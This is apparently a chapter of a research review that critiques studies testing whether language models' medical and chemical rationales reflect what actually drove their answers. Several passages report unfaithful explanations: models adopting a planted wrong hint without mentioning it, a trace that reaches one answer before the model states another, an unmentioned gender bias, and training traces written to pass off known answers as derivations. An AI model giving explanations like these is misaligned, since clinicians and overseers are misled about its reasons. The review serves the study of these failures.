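In some fields, experts have already written the reference rationales as part of their work. At ClinGen, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, curators read scientific papers to judge whether a genetic variant causes a disease, then record a classification and a short explanation of the evidence behind it. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) turns these records into a test for language models.

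In the main task, a model receives the full text of a paper, the variant, the disease and the relevant expert panel's rules. It must choose an evidence code and explain its choice. For example, the code BS3 means strong (S) evidence that the variant is benign (B), from laboratory experiments showing no damage to the protein's function (3).

The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, were fairly good at telling whether a paper pointed towards disease but much worse at proposing the full code. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest precision, and only 42% of the codes it proposed matched those the curators had assigned.

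Queen and colleagues then took only the correct classifications and had a language-model judge compare the model's explanation with the curators'. The two matched if they referred to the same piece of evidence and drew the same conclusion from it.

| Model | Matched, no examples in the prompt | Matched, 30 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
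| o4-mini | 65.7% | 68.3% |

So for between 30% and 51% of the correct classifications, the model's account of the paper didn't match the curators'. Queen and colleagues conclude that these accounts often contain invented or misread results even when the model's chosen code is right.

That conclusion is plausible, but a mismatch isn't always an error. A paper may report several relevant experiments, and a model could correctly describe one that the curators didn't cite. Queen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figures as agreement with curators rather than correctness. In a related task, models listed an average of 2.3 to 3.4 pieces of experimental evidence about a gene from a paper, compared with 1.3 recorded by the curators. Some of the extra findings were probably spurious, but others may have been real results that the curators didn't need.

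The judge adds more uncertainty. Against a manual review of a small sample, it scored 0.744 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Its score dropped slightly, to 0.723, when it was also given the paper.

GPT-4o's increase of 22 percentage points is also hard to interpret. The 30 examples contained curators' explanations without the text of the papers, so GPT-4o could have learned from them how curators write. Queen and colleagues suggest that this led the judge to rate its explanations as more similar to the curators'. If so, GPT-4o improved partly by matching the curators' style rather than by reading the papers better. The examples also changed which classifications GPT-4o got right, so the two percentages cover different sets of answers.

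### Where DeepSeek R1's wrong answers went wrong

CGBench's comparison covers only correct classifications, so it can't show whether bad explanations are more common among wrong ones. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) looked at both correct and wrong answers. They gave DeepSeek R1, which displays its full reasoning trace, 100 randomly chosen questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered 93 correctly, and a practising clinician on the team analysed its reasoning.

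Moëll and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the correct answers as sound. In its trace for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection, for instance, the model rejected one antibiotic because it is unsafe in pregnancy and another because bacteria often resist it, then chose a suitable drug.

The wrong answers came with traces that were mostly right too. In four of the seven cases, DeepSeek R1 identified the patient's condition and then chose the wrong next step:

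- For a leg that had lost its blood supply, it chose surgery and skipped the heparin that should come first.
- For a premature baby with a blood vessel near the heart that had failed to close, it chose surgery because it wrongly considered the baby too old for drug treatment.
- For porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blistering in sunlight, it chose the second-choice drug because the patient's iron level was normal.
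- For a woman whose skin flushed after taking niacin, it chose to switch her medicine rather than treat the side effect.

These traces would score high on a checklist of expert steps. That score may describe the reasoning fairly, but the traces left out the step that mattered to the patient.

Right and wrong answers differed most clearly in the length of their traces, which averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones (p = 0.032). Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold above which to treat traces as less reliable.

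The 5,000-character threshold is uncertain because it is based on only seven wrong answers. If the lengths in each group roughly follow a bell curve, about 25 correct traces and 5 wrong ones would exceed it, so most of the flagged answers would be right. The difference in length may just reflect difficulty, since a hard question can produce both a long trace and a mistake. Length could still be a useful warning, but a clinician couldn't use it to find which sentence is wrong.

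The last notable case involved a newborn vomiting bile. DeepSeek R1 reached the correct option, A, in its reasoning trace but then answered B. This was the only such mismatch in 100 questions, and it is a rare example of unfaithfulness that a reader can see without an experiment. Moëll and colleagues recommend showing clinicians both the trace and the answer, which would have exposed the contradiction.

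### Do clinicians agree with each other?

So far the experts have served as the standard for everyone else, but experts also disagree. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, had models predict from hospital data whether patients had died in hospital or would return within 30 days of leaving. Five clinicians rated the models' rationales from 1 to 5 on three scales. Zhu and colleagues then measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

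κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If raters would agree 40% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.26 means they agreed about 56% of the time, and 0.79 about 87%.

| Prediction and data | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
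|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured records | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Readmission, structured records | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Death, discharge notes | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Readmission, discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The highest and lowest values are both for the task in which clinicians graded rationales about a patient's death. They largely agreed on whether a rationale was accurate and safe, but not on whether it was logical and complete. This makes sense because they could check a lab value against the record, but had to use judgement to decide which risk factors a rationale should mention. A physics derivation leaves less room for that kind of disagreement. But the pattern was reversed in one of the other three tasks.

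These kappas may be based on very few cases, because each clinician rated five of the 25 cases for each task. If Zhu and colleagues drew each clinician's cases independently, any two clinicians would share about one case per task on average. The article doesn't give the actual overlap, so small differences between the values in the table probably mean little.

The clinicians also looked for specific errors. They found false statements about the patient in 28.3% of the 60 false alarms, where the model had predicted a death or readmission that didn't happen, and in none of the 39 correct predictions. This suggests that checking the stated facts could help catch bad predictions. But the clinicians had seen the true outcome, which may have made them search harder for mistakes when the prediction was wrong. There was only one missed death or readmission, so the study provides little evidence about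 that kind of error.

Even a single team can be inconsistent. Moëll and colleagues write in one place that DeepSeek R1 correctly recognised niacin as the cause of the woman's flushing and ruled out rare tumours, but in another that it wrongly blamed rare tumours. On a question about an enzyme, they fault the trace for giving the enzyme a high maximum speed, but elsewhere list a high maximum speed as the correct answer. These are small errors in a long article, but anyone using expert notes as a reference would repeat them.

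### Do language-model judges agree with each other?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge matters by having ten models grade the same rationales from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The larger judges gave similar average scores, between 0.522 and 0.553. Three small Llama models gave much higher scores, between 0.704 and 0.891, even though they were given the expert steps.

Judges can also differ because they measure different things. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) returned to the hint experiments, where models had switched to an answer suggested in the prompt. One method searched each trace for phrases that mention the hint and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

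When the hint was an answer suggested by someone such as a professor, the phrase search and panel classified 97.3% of the traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% that way. Cohen's kappa, a version of the same agreement measure for two raters, was just 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the phrase search and panel classified the trace as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

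A typical disputed trace mentions the hint that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that B is right on independent grounds. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one is more useful to a scientist. Every model in this dataset had chosen a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is suspicious, although some models may have switched by chance.

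The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to check which ranking was better.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested directly whether a judge can see which steps influenced an answer. They first measured the influence of each step. They cut a trace just before the step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

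A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the text so far, a is the step, V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer before the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance after it. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model looked for a mistake twice in its reasoning trace, using very similar words each time. The first check made no difference, but in the second the model found a sign error, which raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have trouble telling from the wording which check mattered.

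Judges also had trouble identifying the consequential steps. The main test used maths problems answered by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its extended thinking switched off. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Du and colleagues asked four models, each the same size or larger, to rate the steps, and scored each model on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the others. The best score was one-ninth of what perfect knowledge would achieve, given the noise in the measurements.

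They then trained models specifically for the task, which they call critics. The critics did much better when the final answer was wrong:

| | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Estimated ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in wrong answers was often the sentence stating the final answer, and a critic can learn to pick that sentence every time. In correct answers, which are the ones people act on, there was very little in the text to show which steps mattered.

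A necessary step can have an advantage of zero. If a model always works out a necessary sum correctly, writing it down doesn't change the chance of reaching the final answer. The results also come from maths and small models, so the exact numbers may not hold for a frontier model diagnosing a patient.

Expert checklists still have a serious problem. In the painful leg example, a physician can say that "give heparin first" is a necessary step, and a judge can confirm that the rationale contains it, but neither can tell from the text whether writing that sentence influenced the answer.

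### Training a model on the rubric

Once a judge can grade rationales automatically, researchers can use the grades to train models. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models this way, both of which could search for medical documents before answering.

Their rubric follows five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the whole process. They wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria with clinicians and tried them on 300 sample traces. An automated procedure merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, removed those almost every trace passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. This left 15 criteria, which a medical expert then edited.

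The training reward has two parts. For each question, the model makes eight attempts, and each attempt earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The outcome advantage Aᴼ is how far an attempt's reward lies above the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. The process advantage Aᴾ comes from the rubric. A judge marks each step on the criteria that apply to it, and the training program compares the result with other steps taken in a similar situation. For step k of attempt i, the total is

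Aᵢ,ₖ = Aᵢᴼ + λ Aᵢ,ₖᴾ, with λ = 0.05.

A step therefore gets most of its credit from the final answer and a little from the rubric. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Rubric reward for the whole attempt added | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Rubric reward for each step added (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

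FaithMed gained an average of 5.8 percentage points over rewarding correct answers alone. (Zhang and colleagues give 10.8 in their introduction, but their results support the smaller figure.) Nearly all of the gain depended on grading individual steps. But the larger model got slightly worse on one benchmark of health questions.

The trained models scored an average of 15.5 points higher on the rubrics than the untrained models. They improved most at acquiring and appraising evidence, but they still met fewer than 20% of the criteria for assessing their own reasoning.

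Zhang and colleagues call this an improvement in faithfulness, but by that they mean that the retrieved evidence supports the reasoning, which is groundedness. Training rewards text that a judge approves of, so a model that settles on an answer early could learn to add a sentence weighing the evidence, which would raise its rubric score even if the sentence never affected an answer. The same rubric also supplied both the reward and the score, so one would expect a higher score after training in any case.

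The accuracy gains are better evidence of a real change, since careful-sounding rationales alone can't make more answers correct. The models may have learned to find better documents or use them more effectively. A direct test of the stated reasons would replace a retrieved document with one that supports a different answer, then check whether the model's answer changes. If the rationale endorses the new document but the answer stays the same, the model could still score well on much of the rubric.

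## Medical exam questions: removing the findings the model cites

Removing the findings that a model cites for a diagnosis (ablation) can test whether they affected its answer. This method needs no expert graders, and it works on closed models because it uses only the question and the response.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tried this method on six models, using 150 questions from MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models, none of which is a current frontier model, were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B.

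Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed the mention of one concept from the question, asked again, and repeated this for the other four. The *Causal Faithfulness Score* (CFS) is the share of removals that changed the answer:

CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts).

Bolla and colleagues report an average of 0.233, or fewer than 1.2 concepts in five, and conclude that most of the cited concepts didn't drive the answers. (Their scores for the six models average 0.25, as do their scores for correct and incorrect answers combined, so the true figure is probably 25%.)

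### A newborn with a heart defect

The paper's worked example is a question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large blood vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to choose what further tests are most likely to find. GPT-4o-mini chose option A, low parathyroid hormone, based on a suspected diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all three of the girl's problems.

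| Cited concept | Is it in the printed case? | Answer after removal | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes (the blood vessel) | Changed to B | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | No | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60.

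But two of the three "causal" concepts aren't in the case as printed. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis, and hypoparathyroidism is another name for the problem described in option A. Bolla and colleagues don't explain what they deleted. If they deleted nothing, they asked the same question twice and the answer changed by chance. If they deleted the text of option A, the model had to pick something else. Either way, the change doesn't show that the concept influenced the original answer. The score is 1/3 if we count only the three concepts that are in the case.

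Even the result for the heart defect is uncertain. In a separate test, Bolla and colleagues reworded this question in three ways, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of them. So a change in the answer after an edit doesn't show that the edit removed something important.

### Answers that change anyway

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero a model nearly always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

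To measure this variation, Bolla and colleagues asked each unaltered question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded how often the model gave the same answer. The table compares the results with those for rewording and for removing a cited concept. The first two columns are calculated from the published consistency scores.

| Model | Answer differs on identical runs | Answer changes after rewording | Answer changes after removing a cited concept |
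|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

OpenBioLLM departs from its usual answer in 27% of identical runs, and removing a cited concept changes its answer 28% of the time. Its score of 0.28 is therefore not evidence that any cited concept mattered. MedGemma departs from its usual answer in only 4% of identical runs, so random variation can't explain most of its 0.23 score. A reader comparing only the scores would still rank OpenBioLLM as the more faithful model.

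Rewording is a stricter comparison because it is meant to change the text while keeping the clinical content. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. Removal had a clearly larger effect only for the other three models. The rewordings aren't perfect controls, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them and may have lost some details. In the newborn case, one version replaced the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features".

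The size of the problem depends on the temperature of the ablation runs, which Bolla and colleagues don't state. At zero, there would be much less random variation than the first column suggests. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), suggests the temperature wasn't zero, because it used the same six models, also with 150 MedQA questions, and ran the medical answers at 0.7. If the ablation runs used 0.7 too, and each removal was compared with a single original run, the first column would understate the noise, because both runs could vary.

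Bolla and colleagues also don't report any control deletions, in which they would remove text that shouldn't matter. The companion paper contains something close to a control. The researchers added a short description such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each question without changing the clinical facts, and 20.3% of answers changed, not far below the 25% that changed when they removed a concept the model had cited. But the added text sometimes contradicted the case. In one question, a 45-year-old white man "presents with" a 25-year-old woman who has double vision, which could confuse any reader.

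### Do correct answers come with worse reasons?

The average score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They argue that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

Unstable answers could produce the same gap. A model that ignores every finding it cites might give the right answer 95% of the time on easy questions and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time on hard ones. If a researcher deleted any finding and asked again, the usual answer would change in 5% of cases on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones. The model would then score 0.05 for its correct answers and 0.40 for its incorrect ones, even though none of the findings affected its answers.

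The other results fit this explanation. Scores were higher on questions that a model answered less consistently (rank correlation between consistency and score −0.466) and on harder questions (0.408). MiniMax's score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. MedGemma's score was 0.90 on the small group of questions it answered least consistently. The model was probably close to undecided on those questions, so almost any edit could change its answer. It is less likely that nine in ten cited concepts were essential there, since removing a concept from MedGemma's other questions rarely made a difference.

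These results don't rule out shortcuts, because a model that recognises a familiar question and ignores the details would also answer consistently and correctly, and deleting findings wouldn't change its answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare correct and incorrect answers that were equally consistent on repeated runs, and Bolla and colleagues don't report that comparison.

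They also warn against treating agreement between models as a reason to trust them. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, a single model's concepts overlapped by only about 7% on average between repeated runs, so the 8.8% is weak evidence that two models reason differently. The matching may have counted "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" as different concepts, which would lower both overlap figures.

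### When either of two findings is enough

Medical findings are often redundant, so a good doctor could still make the right diagnosis with any one finding removed and score close to zero on this test.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the closed models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model 100 MedQA questions and had it give up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and asked again. Unlike the trace-editing tests described earlier, this test changes the question rather than the model's written reasoning.

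In their printed example, a six-month-old boy has repeated infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. These findings point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The model quoted all of these findings. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model could still read about the infections in the next sentence, which said that the boy had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections".

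Redacting both mentions wouldn't have solved the problem, because the silver hair and the blood cells might each be enough for the diagnosis. The table shows the answers of three imaginary models. One gives the diagnosis if either finding is present, one needs both, and one gives it regardless because it recognises the question from its training data.

| Silver hair in the case | Unusual blood cells in the case | Either is enough | Both are needed | Neither is used |
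|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chediak-Higashi | Chediak-Higashi | Chediak-Higashi |
| No | Yes | Chediak-Higashi | Other | Chediak-Higashi |
| Yes | No | Chediak-Higashi | Other | Chediak-Higashi |
| No | No | Other | Other | Chediak-Higashi |

Removing one finding at a time covers only the first three rows. In those rows, a model that uses both findings gives the same results as a model that uses neither, and both score zero. They differ only in the last row, where both findings are removed.

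Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the same objection to the study by Afolabi and colleagues. The review found no other clinical ablation study, which suggests that little work has been done.

Redundancy is a second possible explanation for the correctness paradox. A question is easy when many findings point to the same answer, so models tend to get it right, and deleting any one finding doesn't change their answer. Bolla and colleagues found that symptoms were the least likely concepts to be causal (19.2%) and anatomical findings the most likely (31.8%). They advise clinicians to be careful with explanations based on symptoms. But symptoms may be less often causal because they are more redundant, since a case often lists several that suggest the same disease.

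### What redaction did to the closed models

Afolabi and colleagues found that the models they tested changed their answers after only 10% to 12% of redactions. Unlike Bolla and colleagues, they also counted how often a change made the answer better or worse.

| Model | All redactions that changed the answer | Correct answers made wrong | Wrong answers made correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
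| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Redaction did more harm than good, as one would expect if some of the quoted findings mattered. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. The paper concludes instead that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and takes this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the last two columns are shares of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, so a typical redaction spoiled about 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and fixed about 2.5 (31% of 8).

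The high rate of corrected answers may also come from instability, as in the correctness paradox. Afolabi and colleagues used each developer's default settings and don't report how often a model changed its answer to an unaltered question. Another of their experiments suggests the variation could be large. They showed the models three solved examples before each question and varied the position of the correct options. Gemini's accuracy on the same 100 questions was 80% in one arrangement and 97% in another, so at least 17 answers changed although the medical content was the same. The models showed almost no preference for the position that the examples favoured.

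A wrong hint had a much larger effect than a missing finding. When the researchers added a line stating that an incorrect option was the right answer, the models switched to that option in 72% to 82% of cases. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their short explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but followed it about as often when it mentioned it (80.4%) as when it didn't (79.6%). Following the hint may be reasonable, since the user might know the answer, but leaving it out of the explanation misleads the reader.

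This contrast also shows why hints are easier to interpret than deletions. Nothing else in the question pointed to the wrong option as directly as the hint, so little redundant information could hide the hint's effect.

In the last part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople saw little difference between the models. These ratings concern groundedness and plausibility rather than faithfulness.

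### Measuring how far the answers shift

Random variation matters less if researchers ask a model each version of a question many times and compare the results. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* with three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed, keeping the wording natural. Each tested model then answered every version 50 times.

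In one example, GPT-3.5 preferred a female candidate for a nursing job in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman, who was now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. Swapping a detail can reveal an influence that the explanation leaves out. The Causal Faithfulness Score can't reveal such influences because it tests only the concepts that a model cites.

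Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept. The *causal effect* is how much the spread of answers shifts when the concept changes. They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where P is the spread of answers to the original question, P′ is the spread after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers y:

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)].

If a model's preferred answer falls from 90% of runs to 60% and a single alternative rises from 10% to 40%, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. That is a substantial effect, yet most single reruns would still give the preferred answer.

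The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high when the model often cites the concepts that matter and rarely cites the others.

Even 50 runs per version give noisy estimates, so Matton and colleagues fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts of the same type, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size. The estimate for one test then depends partly on the results for the others, which stops a few odd runs from producing a large apparent effect.

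The researchers applied the method to 30 MedQA questions, this time only removing concepts. They did not change clinical values because it is hard to know how a slightly different measurement should affect the answer.

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The oldest model had the highest score, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. All three scores were positive, which suggests that each model's explanations bore some relation to what influenced its answers. This is a milder conclusion than the one Bolla and colleagues reach.

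Results for single questions show where an explanation goes wrong. One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had a small causal effect (0.07), but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32). The overall score for this question was −0.27, though its credible interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22.

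Redundancy is a problem for this method too. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### Removing findings together

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested such joint removals on five open-weight models. For each of the 500 structured patient cases in their main dataset, they selected eight findings and tested all 256 combinations of keeping or removing them.

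They also replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with a *margin*: the log-probability of one diagnosis minus that of its closest competitor. The interaction between two findings A and B is then

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither),

where v is the margin with those findings present. The truth table above shows how this works if v is simply 1 for Chediak-Higashi and 0 for anything else. For the model that needs only one finding, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the model that needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the model that uses neither, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Joint removal therefore separates the two models that single removals could not.

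A negative interaction can mean that two findings are redundant, but it can also arise when one finding supports a competing diagnosis. Liao and colleagues therefore had five medical reviewers judge 130 of the strongest interactions. The reviewers considered 111 medically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid ones, the absence of recent travel increased a model's support for asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

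| Findings tested | Versions per case | Interaction strength captured | Invalid interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Up to two together | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Up to three together | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The last row is complete by definition because the reviewers chose from interactions of up to three findings, so it doesn't show that three is enough. But testing one finding at a time missed all 11 invalid interactions.

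The margin also measures effects that don't change the answer. In one case, the patient's family history named the disease, myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness. Removing that line lowered a Qwen model's margin by 9.50, a factor of about 13,000 if the logarithms are natural, but the model still ranked the disease first. Under the Causal Faithfulness Score, the family history would have counted as unused.

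Deleting a finding can itself create suspicious interactions. When Liao and colleagues replaced a finding with "not specified" instead of deleting it, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral-7B, a medical model, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for the Qwen model. A researcher who used only deletion would have attributed many interactions to BioMistral that came mostly from the way the text was edited.

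Liao and colleagues didn't examine the models' explanations, so their results show how the models use evidence, not whether their explanations are faithful. A test of stated reasons would have to remove findings jointly, as Liao and colleagues did, and also record which findings each model cited, as Matton and colleagues did.

### Designing a sound ablation test

For the newborn, a sound test would begin with many runs of the unaltered question, to find out how often the model answers "low parathyroid hormone" when nothing has changed. The researcher would then delete something that shouldn't matter, such as the normal birth weight of 3,466 grams, and run that version just as often. If a is the usual answer and c is a cited finding, the effect of c is

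effect(c) = P(a | control deleted) − P(a | c deleted).

If the model gives its usual answer in 95% of runs without the birth weight and 60% without the heart defect, the effect of the heart defect is the difference, 0.35. The calculation would leave out DiGeorge syndrome, which can't be deleted because it isn't in the case. The researcher would also need to remove every mention of a finding, and to repeat some of the tests by replacing the finding with a neutral phrase instead of deleting it.

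The number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, detecting a drop from 95% to 80% four times out of five takes about 75 runs of each version. A question with five findings has 17 versions: the unaltered question, one control, five single removals and ten pairs. That comes to 1,275 runs per question, or about 190,000 for 150 questions. Reading the probabilities directly, as Liao and colleagues did, makes most of the repeats unnecessary, but many closed models don't provide them. The alternative is to pool the results across questions, as Matton and colleagues did.

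To test the rationale, the researcher must also delete relevant findings that the model did not cite. If those deletions change the answer as much as deleting the cited findings does, the rationale doesn't help a doctor tell which findings the answer depended on, even if the effects are large.

Some questions allow an even clearer test. One MedQA question asks for the starting dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The correct dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If the researcher changes the patient's weight to 100 kg, the correct dose becomes 3,000 units, which is also one of the options. A model that uses the weight should switch to 3,000 units, while a model that changes its answer at random is unlikely to choose that option every time. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to edited checklists and other intermediate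 steps, using only tasks where a fixed rule gives the right answer after each edit. It also sets the temperature to zero.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked the models to write such edits themselves. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct, and then answer the new version. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts passed the researchers' automated checks. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, while the distilled DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest Causal Faithfulness Score, succeeded in 10.0%. In one failure, the case described a man with inflamed patches in his bowel, and GPT-4o-mini changed only his sex, which left its answer the same. Not every failure is the model's fault, because the researchers picked the first option that differed from the original answer, and some options may be impossible to reach with a small change. Having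 a doctor choose the options by hand could remove those cases.

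## Molecules: checking claimed chemical groups against the structure

Many claims about a molecule are much easier to check than a description of a medical image, because a program can search the molecule's structure for the claimed features.

### Molecules written as text

A *functional group* is a small arrangement of atoms that tends to behave similarly in any molecule. Examples include the nitro group and the hydroxyl group, which is an oxygen atom with a hydrogen attached and makes ethanol an alcohol. Chemists use these groups to explain how a molecule reacts or why it is toxic, so models often mention them in their stated reasons.

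Language models usually read and write molecules in *SMILES*, a notation that writes a molecule as one line of text. Letters stand for atoms, and most hydrogen atoms are left out. Ethanol is CCO, two carbons followed by an oxygen. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, where the brackets enclose a side branch and the equals sign marks a double bond. Benzene is c1ccccc1, where the lower-case letters mark an aromatic ring and the digits show where the ring closes.

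The same molecule can have several SMILES strings. Ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC. A checking program therefore converts the string into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and looks for the group there. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, does this by exact matching. It will find a hydroxyl group and no nitrogen in ethanol, whichever string it is given.

### Chemists liked Chem-R's reasoning

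The strongest evidence for chemical rationales comes from *Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason through chemistry problems step by step. Chemists with PhDs rated 50 randomly chosen responses from Chem-R and three other models, without knowing which model wrote each one. On a five-point scale where 5 means flawless chemistry and 4 means a minor inaccuracy, Chem-R averaged 4.75 for chemical soundness, compared with 3.95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.45 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.15 for ether0, another chemistry model.

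The chemists also rated how well the reasoning justified the conclusion, and Chem-R's lead over Gemini was much smaller on this rating (4.28 against 4.10). People who see only the text can judge only how plausible the reasoning is, although the rating guide describes this criterion as the faithfulness of the reasoning to the answer.

The way Chem-R learned to reason is concerning, because its example traces were justifications of known answers made to look like derivations. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote them from a prompt that contained the correct answer, a list of functional groups, and an instruction to write "as if you are deducing the answer from scratch".

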